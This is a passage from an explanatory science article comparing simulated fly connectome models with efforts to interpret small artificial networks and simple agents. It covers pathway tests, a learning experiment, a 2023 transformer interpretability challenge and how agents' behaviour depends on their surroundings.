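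The wiring contributes less to the navigation than the first table row suggests. In a separate arena, flies without a mushroom body reached none of the three sources. When the researchers fixed the valence at 1.44, all 20 of these flies reached all three. A constant could replace the 4,608 neurons because the hand-written rule computed which way to turn. The bias that Liu described may also have put the shuffled flies at a disadvantage, since they used a synaptic strength that Shiu's group had chosen for real wiring.

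Tests outside the body give a clearer picture of what the wiring can do. The researchers chose 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and wrote down beforehand what would count as success. Seven passed, including the pathway by which sugar makes the fly extend its proboscis. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input synapses. Several of the failures had identifiable causes:

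| Failure | What the model lacked | Result of supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| The giant fibre, which triggers escape jumps, did not activate its motor neuron | A gap junction | The motor neuron fired |
| Steering neurons could not reduce activity on their own side of the body | Ongoing activity to reduce | Activity on that side fell |
| Every odour activated about two thirds of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in real flies | The right strength for one class of synapse | A typical odour activated about 7% |

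Even a pass could be misleading. Two steering pathways passed because they increased activity in the leg neurons on the expected side, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly would turn towards it.

The excess of active Kenyon cells also spoiled a learning experiment. The researchers added a rule that weakens some of the mushroom body's output synapses when a punishment signal arrives. Flies that received the odour and the signal together then avoided the odour, but so did flies that received the signal alone, because their Kenyon cells were active even without an odour. After the researchers cut the strength of the faulty class of synapse to 15 per cent, only the flies that had received both avoided the odour.

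A trained decoder like the sphinx's could have hidden many of these faults by compensating for them. The untrained model performs worse in places, but its failures show which measurements are missing.

### When the task is written down

An artificial network usually comes with a stated task, a description of its inputs and the error score that training reduced. This makes its behaviour much easier to define than a worm's, but the network may not have learned the intended rule.

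For a public challenge in 2023, the organiser trained a small transformer to label pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1, and asked others to find the rule behind the labels and how the network applied it. The network labelled 98.6 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly.

Two researchers largely worked out the network's method in about 24 working hours. For inputs a and b, it gives the label 1 roughly when

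p[a] + q[b] > s and r[a] + t[b] > u

Here p, q, r and t are lists of learned numbers, with one entry for each possible input, and s and u are fixed thresholds. The formula matched the network's answers on about 91.5 per cent of pairs. In a stricter test, the researchers took the parts of the network's activity that should not matter if their explanation was right and replaced them with values from other inputs. Performance fell only to about 94 per cent.

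The lists did not amount to an equation. The researchers argued that the network had memorised the shapes the labels make on a 113-by-113 grid and filled in the gaps from nearby points. If so, nobody could recover the organiser's rule from the weights, because the network had never learned it. The organiser accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk", because the researchers had argued that the rule could not be recovered instead of finding it. The organiser's one criticism was that they had not explained why the network's errors clustered near curved boundaries between the labels.

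Another researcher later found more structure. In this account, the network treats each value of a as a row of the grid and combines a few simple patterns, such as colouring the right-hand part of a row. Four of the 1,024 neurons in one layer were enough to reproduce 98.7 per cent of the network's answers. Whether this is an algorithm or compressed memorising depends partly on definitions, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

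Failing to find the intended rule is therefore different from failing to explain the network. A computer can list all 12,769 of the network's answers, including the mistakes, so it is clear what an explanation has to account for. Biologists cannot make such a list for a worm, and because worms evolved, there is no intended rule to compare it with.

### Networks that act on their surroundings

Some artificial networks are more like animals because their outputs change their next inputs. AI researchers call such a system an agent. It might steer a simulated robot or play a game.

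The simplest agent has one weight. Suppose it senses its distance from a target and orders a movement of half that distance. What happens next depends on how far each order actually moves it:

| Effect of each order | Distance from the target, step by step |
|---|---|
| As intended | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| Three times as large | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| Five times as large | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

A negative distance means that the agent has overshot the target. The weight is 0.5 in all three cases, but the agent approaches smoothly in the first, zigzags towards the target in the second and gets further away in the third. Explaining its behaviour requires both the weight and the world, just as explaining a worm's crawling requires including the fluid around it.

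An agent's actions also affect which inputs it receives next. ARC's network receives a new random list regardless of its last answer, but an agent that makes a mistake may end up somewhere it never went in training. Its average performance therefore depends on where its actions take it.

An agent's goal can also be uncertain. If the reward in a training corridor is always at the right-hand end, an agent that has learned to go right behaves the same there as one that has learned to find the reward. The reward-seeking network that Ji-An and colleagues re-examined was a similar case, because its choices had looked like planning.

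These questions are still much easier to settle for a simulated agent than for a worm. A researcher has both the agent's weights and the equations of its world, so she can move the reward to the left and restart from the same state. If no signal from the reward reaches the output, the agent cannot be looking for it. She can also replay the agent's commands from a slightly different start, as Minnick and colleagues did, to see whether it relies on feedback. If the agent is a robot on a real floor, she loses part of this advantage, because she has its weights but no exact equations for the floor.
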